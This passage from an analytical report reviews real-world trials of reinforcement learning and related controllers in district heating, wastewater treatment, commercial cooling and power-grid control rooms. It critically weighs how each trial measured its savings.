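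Homes have had much less testing. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports that the peer-reviewed residential field experiments its researchers knew of lasted 43 days in total. *Real-World Implementation of Reinforcement Learning Based Energy Coordination* describes a live pilot closer to the needs of a power grid, in which RL coordinated the electricity use of eight homes to test whether they could adjust their demand to support the grid. This is a much safer task than switching power lines.

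### STORM: learned forecasts, planned control

An EU-funded project developed the STORM controller for district heating and cooling and tested it in Rottne, a small Swedish town, and Heerlen in the Netherlands. Van Oevelen, Vanhoudt and colleagues (2020), in *Testing and performance evaluation of the STORM controller in two demonstration sites*, call it self-learning and mention RL as a promising approach for such networks. The controller they describe works differently:

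1. A forecaster uses machine learning to predict heat demand and estimates how much of it the buildings could shift.
2. A planner calculates the best heat plan for the network from those forecasts.
3. A tracker divides the plan among the buildings. A small program for each building works out how much it can contribute within its own limits.

The forecaster learns from past data, and the buildings' programs use models of how each building behaves, but no part of this process learns a policy from rewards for its own actions. STORM is closer to MPC with learned forecasts, so its results are not evidence for RL. The trials are still informative because the same measurement problems would arise with any controller that shifts heat demand.

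In Rottne, two wood-burning boilers supply up to 2.5 megawatts. In cold weather, a third boiler burns expensive rapeseed fuel to cover the rest. STORM tried to reduce these peaks through nine large customer connections, which account for about 34% of the town's heat consumption. It altered the outdoor temperature reading that each building's controller received. If the reading is too high, the building draws less heat for a while. The team set cautious comfort limits to avoid complaints, which reduced the possible saving.

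For the baseline, Van Oevelen and colleagues took data from July 2015 to January 2019 and removed every hour that STORM might have affected, from one hour before a control action to 23 hours after it. They then averaged the heat load for each combination of outdoor temperature and hour of the day.

An average hides peaks, however. Suppose the load at a certain temperature and hour averages 2.4 megawatts, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The average never reaches the 2.5-megawatt threshold, but if the variation follows a normal distribution, the actual load exceeds it about 31% of the time. A baseline built from averages alone would contain too little peak heat and make the controller look worse than it was. The team therefore added up probabilities:

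expected hours above l = Σₜ P(Lₜ ≥ l)

where Lₜ is the uncertain load in hour t and l is any chosen level. On the historical data, the estimated durations were off by an average of only 7.9 hours out of about 18,000.

The evaluation covered March, April, November and December 2018 and January 2019. Only four of the controlled buildings had usable data.

| Heat, MWh | Expected without STORM | Measured | Change |
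|---|---|---|---|
| Four controlled buildings | 974.8 | 962.1 | −12.7 |
| Whole network | 7,220.2 | 7,289.3 | +69.1 |
| Peak heat, above 2.5 megawatts | 241.5 | 234.1 | −7.4 |

Peak heat fell by 3.1%, but demand outside the four buildings was 81.8 MWh higher than expected, 11 times the reduction in peak heat. A large new building that joined the network around January 2019 may explain part of this difference.

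Without January, the reduction in peak heat would be 12.7% instead of 3.1%. Van Oevelen and colleagues give both figures and suggest that the true potential is well above the lower one. The new building is a good reason to question January's result, but dropping the worst month after seeing the data makes the saving look four times as large. Subtracting the new building's meter readings, if the utility had them, would have been a fairer correction.

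Short tests in Rottne gave clearer evidence that the buildings respond to control. The team made the outdoor temperature reading 5 to 8 °C too low for two hours, so the buildings stored extra heat. Their combined load rose by 46% to 96% from just before each test. Such a large and immediate change is hard to attribute to anything else. The tests show that the buildings can shift demand, but savings also depend on doing so at the right hours.

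### Heerlen: a safety limit as an accidental switch

The network in Heerlen draws warm and cold water from flooded coal mines, and heat pumps in the buildings raise or lower its temperature. Building owners had not authorised STORM to control their equipment, so STORM instead set maximum flows at the stations that link two groups of buildings to the main pipeline.

A safety setting limited how cold the water returning from the buildings could get. At first the limit was 12 °C, which cancelled out STORM's effect. On 21 February, the team lowered it to 8 °C and STORM began to influence the flow. Average outdoor temperatures before and after the change were almost the same, 8.7 and 8.5 °C, so the team could compare the two periods without a weather model.

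In the first group of buildings, each cubic metre of pipeline water delivered 49% more heat, and the average flow fell by 7.5%. In the second group, each cubic metre delivered 37% more heat, and the flow fell by 34%. Van Oevelen and colleagues treat the increase in heat per cubic metre as potential extra capacity, because the same pipeline could serve more customers if each needed less water.

In the first group, each cubic metre delivered 49% more heat, so the flow should have fallen by about a third to supply the same amount. It fell by only 7.5%, which implies that these buildings drew roughly 38% more heat from the pipeline at nearly the same outdoor temperature. Something other than the controller may have changed between the two periods. The controller was supposed to widen the temperature difference between incoming and returning water by cooling the returning water, but about a third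 of the increase came from incoming water that was 1.0 °C warmer during the test.

In the second group, the two changes nearly cancel out and the heat drawn falls by about 10%, which is closer to what a controller alone would produce. Switching the safety limit back and forth several times would have shown whether the effect appeared each time.

### Lleida: wastewater advice from an estimated model

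IBM and the water company Aqualia ran a one-year pilot at a wastewater plant in Lleida, Spain. *IBM Cognitive Technology Helps Aqualia to Reduce Costs and Save Resources* reports that the plant used 13.5% less electricity and 14% less of the chemicals that remove phosphorus, and produced 17% less sludge. The plant also removed more nitrogen, especially in cold conditions.

The system worked in advisory mode. According to WaterWorld's *Spanish wastewater “smart plant” cuts energy, sludge and chemical use* (2016), operators received recommendations every two hours, seven days a week, at a plant that handles 96,000 cubic metres a day. A related IBM patent, *Concise state model for operational optimization of wastewater treatment unit(s)*, covers controlling the recycling and flow pumps and the oxygen level in the tanks.

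Whether Lleida counts as an RL result depends on how the software arrived at its advice. The team modelled the plant as a constrained Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the chosen action, and the plan must minimise cost within set limits. *Unleashing Analytics to Reduce Costs and Improve Quality in Wastewater Treatment* (Zadorojniy, Wasserkrug and colleagues, 2019) describes how they used past sensor data to build a simulation model and a program that estimates the plant's current state. They also estimated the probability P(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′.

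Given these probabilities, finding the best policy is a calculation. A standard version looks for x(s,a), the share of time that the plant spends in state s with action a:

minimise Σ c(s,a) x(s,a)

subject to

- Σ n(s,a) x(s,a) ≤ N
- Σₐ x(s′,a) = Σₛ,ₐ P(s′|s,a) x(s,a), for every state s′
- Σ x(s,a) = 1, with every x(s,a) ≥ 0

Here c is the running cost, n could be the nitrogen left in the water, and N is its permitted average. The second condition requires the plant to enter each state as often as it leaves it, and the third requires the shares of time to add up to one.

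In a simplified example with a single state, low aeration costs €70 an hour and leaves 12 milligrams of nitrogen per litre, while high aeration costs €100 and leaves 8. If the average must not exceed 10, the cheapest plan uses each setting half the time, at €85 an hour. A real plant has far more states. *Operational optimization of wastewater treatment plants* (Zeltyn, Zadorojniy and colleagues, 2016) presents a method that splits the problem into smaller parts and still gets close to the best solution.

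The Lleida pilot is better described as planning with an estimated model than as reinforcement learning (RL), because the team estimated the model first and then optimised over it. Some RL methods also estimate a model and plan with it, but they keep trying actions and learning from the results. Zadorojniy and colleagues list "reinforcement learning" among their paper's keywords, and Zadorojniy calls a similar method constrained reinforcement learning in a later IBM patent application. Planning and RL share the mathematics of states, actions and long-term costs. A policy planned this way can also specify a decision for every state in advance, as an RL policy does and MPC does not.

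The baseline was the plant's earlier operation, when its operators did not have real-time information. Any change in the weather or the incoming sewage between the two periods would affect the result. The operators also received better information along with the recommendations, so some of the saving could have come from the information itself. WaterWorld published the same three percentages in May 2016 while describing the pilot as still in progress, so it is unclear whether the final figures cover the whole year.

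The unit of measurement can also change the conclusion. *LLEIDA WWTP (Spain)*, a case study by the supplier CREAtech360, gives electricity use before and after the company installed other control software at a Lleida wastewater plant run by Aqualia. Consumption rose by 3.3% per cubic metre of water but fell by 21.8% per kilogram of pollution removed. These figures can both be true if the plant removed more pollution from each cubic metre. A percentage change in electricity use is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the plant received and removed.

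Operators in Tucson, Arizona, used machine-learning advice on aeration from April 2022 to July 2024. *Development and deployment of data driven optimization models* reports that they followed it 65% of the time and that power use fell by an estimated 15 to 20%. It is unclear from the description whether the software used RL. The 65% figure is still useful, and the DeepThermal team didn't report how often operators followed the advice at its power stations.

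### Commercial cooling: alternate days

The best comparison comes from trials outside the utilities by DeepMind, Google and Trane. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, by Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, reports energy savings of about 9% and 13% at two sites, each over three months. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the first site as a university cooling plant and the second as a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The survey treats the trials as two field experiments, not as proof of lasting, large-scale use.

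In this kind of cooling plant, chillers remove heat from water that is pumped around the buildings, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. Every five minutes, the RL system chose 12 values, including temperature setpoints and which equipment to run.

The program generated up to 100,000 permitted combinations, and a group of neural networks predicted each one's energy use and its effect on 24 quantities that had to stay within limits, such as temperatures. The program discarded combinations likely to break a limit. From the rest, it usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use plus a penalty for uncertainty. Occasionally it gave uncertain combinations a bonus instead, to learn more about them.

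In an invented example, the networks predict 500 kilowatts for setting A, with a disagreement of 5, and 480 for setting B, with a disagreement of 40. If the full disagreement is added as a penalty, A scores 505 and B scores 520, so the program normally picks A, the lower score. When exploring, it subtracts the disagreement instead, which gives 495 for A and 440 for B and makes B the more likely choice.

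The networks retrained daily on the latest data. They learned some relationships, such as the effect of the number of water pumps, better from the RL system's records than from those of the old rules. The old rules had produced about ten times as much data but rarely varied the settings.

The building management system checked every command for safety and could change it or return control to the old rules. The team also used rules to decide how many chillers to run, because starting or stopping one has effects that last for hours. The learned part looked only 15 minutes ahead. The trial is therefore good evidence that RL can choose efficient settings for current conditions, but weak evidence that it can plan storage over a day, as it would have to in a heating network or pumping station.

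The old rules and the RL system controlled the plant on alternate days. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran once on every day of the week over a fortnight. The team discarded data from the first two hours after each switch to limit the effect of one controller on the other's results. They grouped the hours by outdoor temperature and cooling demand, compared the controllers within each group, and weighted the differences by the time spent in each group.

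The baseline was unusually strong because the team had tuned the old rules before the trial, so Luo and colleagues expect a larger gain over an average plant. They attribute some of the saving to the RL system sometimes running the cooling towers harder, which used more electricity there but let the chillers run more efficiently and lowered total electricity use.

The direction of the result is more certain than the exact percentages. The gain was larger in cool weather and at low demand, and smaller when the equipment was working close to its maximum, so the average saving depends on how it is calculated. Suppose a plant spends 70% of its hours at low demand, where RL saves 15%, and 30% at high demand, where RL saves 4% but the plant uses three times as much electricity per hour. Averaging the percentages by time gives 11.7%, but total electricity use falls by 8.8%. Luo and colleagues do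 not make clear whether they averaged percentages or amounts of energy.

The trial also lasted only three months at one site, mostly between summer and autumn, so it cannot establish a yearly saving. The gain grew during the trial, possibly because the system was learning, but the team also fixed software faults and the weather became more favourable. The trial could not separate these effects.

### Choosing a comparison

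The trials differ more in how they measured the saving than in how large a saving they report.

| Trial | Comparison | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Lund | Earlier years, corrected for temperature | Other changes in the buildings |
| Grenoble | Prediction from past data | Errors in the prediction |
| Rottne | Usual load at the same temperature and hour | New customers, unusual demand |
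| Heerlen | Earlier period with similar weather | Other changes in demand |
| Lleida | Earlier operation | Weather, incoming sewage, better information |
| Commercial cooling | Alternate days, matched for weather and demand | Untested seasons, effects that carry over |

Repeatedly switching between the two controllers is the strongest of these designs because a new customer or a repaired pump affects the results of both, whereas in a before-and-after comparison the same event can affect only one controller's results.

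District heating trials could not simply copy the daily schedule, however, because a heavy building may take days to respond fully to a change in heating. If the gap between its current temperature and its final steady temperature shrinks as exp(−t/τ), with τ = 60 hours, about 97% of the gap remains after two hours and 45% after two days. A controller that lets the building cool on Monday would appear to save energy, while the one that takes over on Tuesday would have to use extra heat to warm it up again. Switching every two weeks and discarding the first few days of each period would reduce this problem, but a single heating season would then contain only about a dozen periods.

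A trial can also run both controllers at the same time in different buildings, though none of the headline savings in the table comes from such a comparison. Suppose heat use falls by 20% in buildings with RL and by 12% in similar buildings that keep their old rules. The RL buildings then use 0.80 / 0.88, or about 91%, of what they would have used if they had followed the other buildings' trend, a saving of about 9%. This comparison accounts for a mild winter or a rise in heat prices, but not for new windows in only one group.

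With enough buildings, a utility could assign the controllers at random and swap them halfway through the winter. Each building would then serve as its own baseline, and comparison with the other group would account for changes in the weather. An RL system that keeps learning would need extra care, because its early mistakes would affect the results from its first weeks in a building but not its last. The utility would have to decide before the trial whether to count that learning period, and which faults or new connections would justify excluding data.

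## Software installed in grid control rooms

In November 2019, the Chinese grid company Jiangsu Electric Power installed an RL agent in its control centre to choose voltage setpoints for power plants around the city of Zhangjiagang. This is the best-documented installation of RL in a high-voltage grid control room. The agent received live data, but the published results are calculations of what its commands would have done. TenneT, the Dutch transmission system operator, has since given its operators a program that recommends changes to the grid's layout, but it uses search rather than RL.

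### Jiangsu: new voltage setpoints every five minutes

Diao, Shi and colleagues (2020) describe the Jiangsu system in *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation*. Most of them worked at GEIRI North America, a research institute, and Jiangsu Electric Power funded the project. The part of the grid they chose has 45 substations, about 100 lines at 220 kilovolts and above, and five power plants with 12 generators.

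The control centre's energy management system (EMS) collects measurements and estimates the state of the grid. It saves a snapshot every five minutes. The agent receives 300 to 500 values from each snapshot, including voltages and the power on each line. It returns five voltage setpoints, one for each plant, and all the generators in a plant share the same setpoint. The calculation takes less than 20 milliseconds.

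The agent has to keep every voltage between 0.97 and 1.07 times its nominal value and every line within its limit. It also tries to cut the energy lost as heat in the lines by at least 0.5%. Raising the voltage reduces these losses because the same power then needs less current, and the heat grows with the square of the current. If all voltages rose by 1% and customers drew the same power, losses would fall by about 2%.

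The reward is negative whenever a voltage or line is outside its limits. If everything is within limits and losses fall, the agent earns 50 points plus 10 for each percentage point of reduction, so a 3% cut earns 80. If losses rise by 2% or more, it gets −100.

Diao and colleagues trained the agent with soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm that also did best in the Espoo heating simulation. It uses one neural network, the actor, to choose actions and two others, the critics, to estimate their Q-values. Training works as follows:

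1. The actor reads a snapshot and produces a range of setpoints for each plant, centred on the one it favours. The program draws a setpoint at random from each range.
2. A power-flow program calculates the voltages, line loads and losses that would result, and these determine the reward.
3. The program stores the snapshot, the setpoints, the reward and the resulting state in a memory that holds at least 100,000 such steps. It can train on each step many times.
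4. The critics learn from random samples of this memory. The algorithm relies on the lower of their two estimates, to counter the same bias towards overestimates that troubles offline RL.
5. The actor shifts towards setpoints with high estimates, but earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied.
6. The program tries again on the same snapshot until it meets the targets, the power-flow calculation fails, or it runs out of attempts (10 to 40). Then it moves on to another snapshot.

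The bonus for variety is what makes the method "soft". SAC maximises

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( rₜ + αH(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

where H is the entropy, a measure of how random the policy's choice is in state sₜ, and α, the temperature, sets how much that randomness is worth. With a fixed list of options, the best policy under this objective chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α). Suppose two setpoints have Q-values of 10 and 9. At α = 1, the policy picks the better one 73% of the time and keeps testing the other. At α = 0.2, it picks the better one more than 99% of the time.

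After the system was installed, three training processes with different settings ran in parallel. The team updated them twice a week and used the best resulting agent. Between 3 December 2019 and 13 January 2020, the system collected 7,249 snapshots, and the agent found valid controls for 99.41% of them. At least one voltage was out of range in 1,019 snapshots. The agent fully corrected 1,014 of these and improved the other five. Losses fell by 3.64% on average.

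### What the Jiangsu figures measure

All these figures come from power-flow calculations. The team entered the agent's setpoints into the program that the operators use and recorded the calculated voltages and losses. This is better evidence than a result on an invented network, because every calculation started from the actual state of a real grid. But the team reported no measurements taken after generators had received the commands. Diao and colleagues write that the agent "adjusted" the setpoints every five minutes, which is easy to misread as closed-loop control, though their conclusion describes the work as numerical simulations in a real-time operational environment.

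Each calculation behind the 3.64% saving started from the grid as the existing controls had left it. Had the agent been in control, its setpoints from five minutes earlier would already have been in place, and each new decision would have changed much less. The figure therefore estimates the benefit of replacing the existing setpoints at a given moment. It doesn't show how often the generators would have had to change their voltage, or whether they would have followed the commands exactly.

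The data set also leaves some doubt about how demanding the test was. One snapshot every five minutes over those 42 days would make about 12,100, so roughly 40% are missing, and Diao and colleagues do not explain why. They trained only on snapshots for which the power-flow calculation had found a solution. If the missing snapshots failed that check, they may have included some of the hardest cases.

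The team added two more copies of the data, shuffled them, and put 80% in the training set and 20% in the test set. If they shuffled all three copies together, about 96% of the test cases would also have appeared in the training set. Even without the copies, a random split puts snapshots taken five minutes apart in both sets, and these are often nearly identical. It is unclear how many of the 7,249 snapshots the agent had already trained on when it produced the reported results.

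A companion study, *Rethink AI-based Power Grid Control* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2020), examines whether the task needed RL. It uses 10,433 snapshots from the same control centre, covering January to March 2020, with 1,000 held back for testing. It compares four ways of choosing setpoints to bring voltages and line loads back within limits.

| Method | Unsolved, out of 1,000 | Average attempts per solved case |
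|---|---|---|
| Random setpoints, up to 1,000 attempts | 13 | 12.0 |
| SAC, drawing from its ranges | 16 | 2.9 |
| SAC, using its favoured setpoints | 22 | 1 |
| Imitation learning | 21 | 1 |

Random guessing, with a power-flow calculation to check each guess, solved the most cases. It needed 12 attempts on average, but that many calculations should fit easily into the five minutes between snapshots. A success rate above 99% is weak evidence of the RL agent's skill, because most of the voltage problems were easy to solve in the simulator.

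The imitation learner did as well as SAC in a single attempt and was much simpler to train. Zhou and colleagues collected about 20,000 random choices that had worked and trained a neural network to reproduce them. Training took three passes through the data and needed no reward function. SAC failed to learn a good policy when the reward for success was too small.

RL had little advantage because, as in the ISO New England tests, the task involves almost no planning over time. Each snapshot needs only one good set of setpoints, and that choice does not affect the next snapshot. The comparison did not include reducing losses, where random guesses would probably do worse because finding the best setpoints is harder than finding acceptable ones.

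### The closed-loop pilot and later work

In 2020, Diao and colleagues wrote that a pilot was under way to let RL control voltage in closed loop in a small zone. The agent would switch capacitors, which raise the voltage, and reactors, which lower it. The pilot would have moved the work from live calculations to a trial on equipment, but two later papers by members of the team do not report its outcome. In one of them, the simulation study with ISO New England, Shi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the practical use of RL in power systems was still "nascent".

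The other, *Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025), describes a similar system on a server in a provincial control centre in East China. This system also receives a snapshot every five minutes, and a power-flow program checks each proposed action. In one experiment, the team trained an agent on about 6,000 snapshots and tested it on about 3,000. The agent corrected every voltage problem and cut losses by about 1%.

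Other agents relieved overloaded lines by changing generator output. The team collected 51,891 snapshots for these agents from January to July 2020. One agent controlled 150 generators and had to keep five major transmission routes below 90% of their limits. It needed at most three attempts and changed generation by no more than 5%. Another handled all the province's high-voltage lines in at most four attempts, with changes of up to 8%.

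The RL agent's savings were calculated against a conventional automatic voltage control system that already ran around the clock in this province, a more useful baseline than an uncontrolled grid. This may also explain why losses fell by only 1%, compared with 3.64% around Zhangjiagang, though the two areas and periods differ in other ways. The calculations support the conclusion that the conventional system had left some room for improvement, which is narrower than the paper's claim of "superior performance over existing approaches". They don't show that the agent could replace the conventional system, and they again include no measurements from after a command took effect.

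### GridOptions: switching plans for Dutch operators

New solar parks were congesting a weak part of TenneT's 110-kilovolt grid by pushing more power through it than the lines could safely carry. Operators can often relieve an overloaded line by splitting a substation in two. They do this by opening the busbar coupler, the switch that joins the substation's two sets of conductors. This needs no new equipment, and modern circuit breakers can often withstand tens of thousands of operations (Han, Xu and Hill, 2026, *Power Grid Topology Control*).

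*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version of the program TenneT built for this task. In the evening, operators check whether any line is forecast to overload the next day, either in normal operation or after the loss of a single element. GridOptions proposes a layout of nine substations for each hour of the day, with at most three couplers open at a time.

The program first calculates the line loads for every permitted layout in every hour. A full alternating-current calculation would take too long, so it uses the "DC" approximation, a set of linear equations that ignores voltage differences and losses. It discards layouts that overload a line, then keeps a smaller set of layouts that stay safe for as many consecutive hours as possible. The team calls this step "Tetris selection" because it fills the day with long-lasting layouts, starting with the longest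 and then covering the hours with the fewest options.

The program then joins these layouts into plans for the whole day. It treats each layout at each hour as a point on a map and gives every move between points a penalty based on line loading and the amount of switching. The route across the map with the lowest total penalty is a plan. The following invented example has two layouts and three periods, and its figures show the load on the fullest line.

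| Layout | Morning | Midday | Evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| All couplers closed | 92% | 98% | 80% |
| One coupler open | 85% | 75% | 99% |

Let a plan's score be the sum of the three loads plus w points for each change of layout, where lower is better and all couplers start closed. Never switching scores 92 + 98 + 80 = 270. Opening the coupler in the morning and closing it for the evening scores 85 + 75 + 80 = 240, plus 2w. If w is 5, that plan has the lowest score, 250. If w is 20, it scores 280, and leaving the couplers closed is best.

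No one can say exactly how many percentage points of load a switching operation is worth, so GridOptions repeats the calculation with many random sets of weights. It then groups similar plans and keeps about 20 to 30 good ones that use different substations or are best on different criteria. The operators' usual power-flow software runs a full calculation on each, and the results appear on a dashboard.

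Researchers call this kind of selection quality-diversity optimisation. Other quality-diversity programs often use evolutionary search, the method that competed with RL in the Espoo simulation. The first version of GridOptions instead calculated every permitted layout and used a standard shortest-path algorithm.

Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans often reduced the load on congested lines by 10 to 20%. On one example day, switching two substations in the morning relieved congestion for several hours. The team calculated these effects for forecast conditions and did not measure them on days when operators carried out the plans. They also say the plans were much better than those operators often considered, but give no figures for the comparison.

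In the first deployment of GridOptions, TenneT ran the full search on past days and agreed a fixed shortlist of plans with the operators, to be updated perhaps once a month. Each evening the program tested only that shortlist against the new forecast. The full search took too long to run every day, and new plans would have required operators to study a set of unfamiliar layouts each evening.

### Why search came before RL

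Viebahn and colleagues do not explain why they chose search over RL, but the tool's requirements suggest several reasons. There were only nine substations, so the program could calculate every permitted layout. Operators could wait about an hour for an answer, so they did not need a policy that responds in milliseconds. They also wanted several plans to choose from, because they might know something that was missing from the forecast, and an ordinary RL policy offers one action for one fixed set of priorities.

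A search can also run on a changed grid as soon as someone updates the grid model, whereas an RL agent may need retraining. *Network Topology Optimisation*, a review of such tools by Britain's grid operator, NESO, lists this sensitivity to network changes among the weaknesses of machine learning, along with difficulty handling several objectives at once and limited interpretability.

RL becomes more attractive as the grid gets larger and there is less time to make decisions. Viebahn and colleagues wanted to extend GridOptions to more substations and to decisions closer to real time, and they named machine learning as one way to speed it up. They cite as an example the RL planner by Fuxjäger and colleagues, which combined a neural network with an optimiser. An RL agent could suggest promising layouts while the existing software still checked each one.

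### Exact answers for a congested day

TenneT researchers and their partners showed how far search could go without learning, using one highly congested day on part of the Dutch grid (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026, *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*). With the usual layout, losing a single element would have loaded at least one line to 100% or more of its limit in every hour, with a peak of 144%.

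There were between about 19,600 and 39,200 possible layouts for each hour, which gives more than 10¹⁰⁰ possible plans for the day. But operators do not want to change the layout every hour. If a plan changes the layout at most five times, there are only 44,552 ways to divide the 24 hours into blocks with a constant layout.

The best layout for each block can then be found separately. For a given division of the day into blocks B, the lowest achievable worst load is

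L = max over B [ min over g ( max over t in B of L(g,t) ) ]

where L(g,t) is the highest line load with layout g in hour t, after the worst single failure. Suppose the best layout for the first half of the day peaks at 92% and the best for the second half at 97%. Then the plan's worst load is 97%, and no other pair of layouts can improve on it without moving the time of the switch. The algorithm repeats this for every division and keeps each plan that no other plan beats on all four of TenneT's criteria: line load, number of open couplers, number of changes, and hours away from the usual layout.

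Once the line loads had been calculated, it took less than three minutes to find 83 different trade-offs, many of which could be achieved with a huge number of different plans. One plan kept the worst load at about 80% with five layout changes, while others kept it below 100% with a single change. Every plan that stayed below 100% avoided the usual layout all day.

The team also ran an evolutionary search on the same problem, with a limit of 30 minutes. The best version of the search found nine of the 83 trade-offs and no plan below 100%. An operator who saw only those results might have concluded that switching could not solve the problem and paid generators to change their output instead. Researchers can detect such failures by comparing the results with the exact answers, and they could check an RL agent the same way.

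Groeneveld and colleagues tested the method on only one day, treated the forecast as certain, and used the DC approximation throughout. NESO puts the typical error of that approximation at 1 to 2%, but says it can reach about 25%, so a plan with a calculated load of 98% could overload a line. Calculating the loads for every layout also takes substantial time before the three-minute search can begin. The algorithm cannot yet minimise the number of switches that staff must operate to get from one layout to the next, which TenneT considers important.

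Groeneveld and colleagues suggest training a neural network to imitate the exact algorithm's plans, so that the network could give near-instant advice. As in Jiangsu, training might rely on good examples instead of trial and error.

### Evolutionary search in Belgium and Germany

Elia Group is developing a tool that uses evolutionary search. Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut (2026), in *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites*, report that staff who plan grid operations at two European TSOs are evaluating it. The tool has tighter time limits than GridOptions. Operators in Germany usually spend about 45 minutes looking for useful layouts, and those in Belgium try to finish in under 30. The software has to deliver its proposals within 15 minutes so that people have time to review them.

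Its algorithm, MapElites, keeps a collection of layouts grouped by how far they depart from the usual one, for instance by the number of split substations. It randomly alters layouts in the collection, calculates the resulting overloads, and keeps a new layout if it is better than the existing one in its group. The collection therefore includes both minor and drastic changes. Graphics processors test tens of thousands of layouts per second with the DC approximation, and a full power-flow calculation checks the most promising ones.

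The tool does not check short-circuit currents or whether the grid would remain stable in the seconds after a fault, so operators have to check these themselves. Westerbeck and colleagues note that a trained RL policy can also produce results quickly in situations that resemble its training data. Their search needs no training and starts over with each forecast.

Measuring what such tools would save is difficult even with real data. *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization of Real-World Power Transmission Systems using Branch-and-Benders-Cut* (2026) describes tests, conducted with German transmission system operators, of an exact optimiser on 71 past days using a grid model with about 3,000 buses. The researchers decided against comparing its choices with the operators' actual decisions because the operators may have had better forecasts later in the day and the model left out some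 of the limits they had to respect. Operators also said that some of the proposed actions might not be worth the effort involved, such as coordinating with power-plant staff.

### How common these tools are

NESO's review gives the widest view of what TSOs use, drawing on interviews with nine TSOs and six suppliers and on published information about other operators. It found tools for optimising the grid's layout partly developed and in operation at 13 TSOs in Europe, Asia and the United States. The review does not divide the 13 by stage of use or by method, so it does not show how many use RL. Its general findings still indicate what is common and what is rare among TSOs.

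| Practice | How common NESO found it |
|---|---|
| Choosing layouts by hand or with separate tools | All TSOs |
| Layout software at least partly in operation | 13 TSOs |
| Use in planning operations ahead of time | The main use |
| Products adapted for decisions within the day or from day to day | A handful of cases |
| DC calculation followed by a full check | Mature and widely available |
| Machine learning | Early work at a handful of TSOs |
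| Software fully built into a TSO's control systems | None |

Software described as "in operation" is usually advisory: a support team runs it and passes its advice to the control room. NESO concludes that current tools are used only in test environments or for limited control-room support. It found no tool that could automatically manage line loads, voltage and stability together at full scale.

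Even simple tools can be valuable. NESO reports that one supplier's program in North America saved $100 million in congestion costs, but does not say over what period or how the saving was calculated. The review describes the software behind such savings as basic, so the figure is not evidence for RL.

In Britain, NESO estimates that considering two or three switching actions together, instead of the usual one, could save another 1 to 3% of the cost of balancing the grid. That cost was £2.5 billion in 2023/24, so the upper end is about £75 million a year. Some university studies suggest that more complex switching could halve the cost of congestion, but NESO considers so many simultaneous actions impractical for a control room. It plans to start with a DC-based tool by March 2028 and have a complete system in 2036, leaving deep learning to a separate research programme.

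### AI4REALNET and AINETUS: RL assistants for operators

The main European attempt to bring RL into control rooms is AI4REALNET, a research project on power grids, railways and air traffic. It has a budget of about €4 million and runs from October 2023 to March 2027, according to its coordinator, Ricardo Bessa of the Portuguese institute INESC TEC (Bessa, in *AINETUS*). The partners include TenneT, France's transmission system operator RTE, and enliteAI, whose RL system won the 2022 grid competition.

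The project studies three ways to divide work between a person and software: the person has full control, the two learn from each other, or the software acts alone under supervision. One of its two power-grid studies examines the move from simulation to real operation. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* describes that study's two aims as coping with real-world conditions and alerting the operator when limited data prevent the software from acting fully on its own.

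In 2026, the project released its grid software as AINETUS, an open-source set of components. RL agents suggest changes to the grid's layout or to generator output. Another component tries to predict when an agent is about to fail, so that the operator is warned in time to take over. Other components estimate how uncertain a recommendation is or use a neural network to calculate power flows quickly. A shared screen shows the state of the grid, upcoming risks and the suggested actions, which the operator can adopt.

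The results so far concern the software and its behaviour in simulation. By September 2025, the project had defined 62 performance measures and 12 test scenarios, according to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NetWork operation*. The measures include accuracy, robustness, and the operator's workload and trust. The team had also built programs that imitate cyberattacks and equipment failures to stress-test the agents.

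An agent trained by imitation outperformed the project's deep RL baselines, which fits the pattern from Jiangsu. The agent used "soft labels", which generally means that each training example gives weight to several good actions instead of marking one as correct. CORDIS does not give the size of the difference.

Bessa planned to combine the components in April 2026 on a virtual machine (a self-contained software environment) on the computers of the grid operator RTE. This would test whether the parts work together but would not by itself connect them to the grid. LF Energy, which now hosts the software, lists it at the "sandbox" stage on its page *AINETUS*. It recommends that TSOs validate agents in Grid2Op, the simulator from the RTE competition, before using them in operation. In a talk scheduled for September 2026, Sampaio (2026), also of INESC TEC, likewise presented Grid2Op as the environment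 for training and validation and did not mention use on a live grid.

Other developers are working on more realistic training. At the same conference, Jendrian (2026), of the Technical University of Munich and the company Nodus Software, planned to demonstrate RL agents that respond after a line or other element has failed. The agents control individual breakers and disconnectors, the switches that operators use, and a rule blocks invalid combinations. They train with PowSyBl, an open-source program for analysing grids, which calculates the effects of each failure and response. The planned demonstration shows the proposed switching on a control-room-style map, but it uses SimBench, a public test network.

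## Deployments known from company and press reports

At Drayton Valley, Alberta, RL agents experimented on a pilot plant whose treated water went to the sewer. By June 2025, an AI system was reportedly adjusting chemical doses and filter cleaning at the main plant, which supplies drinking water to the town's population of about 8,000. Hemmadi (2025), in *The very boring ways AI is actually changing the world*, described the software as "at the controls". That would be a more advanced deployment than any in the published water studies. But nearly all the figures come from the software's supplier, the start-up RLCore, or from organisations with ties to it.

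### The ISL Adapt pilot

Drayton Valley hired ISL Engineering to replace its ageing waterworks. Through the ISL Adapt initiative, the firm brought in researchers from the University of Alberta and from Amii, the province's machine-intelligence institute. They set up a miniature treatment plant inside the full-size one. It was running by October 2020, according to the University of Alberta's *AI pilot project aims to make water treatment greener, more efficient* (2020). The team hoped to save chemicals and energy and to make the expensive filter membranes last longer. They gave the pilot many sensors that ordinary plants lack, so an agent trained there could lack some of its inputs at other plants.

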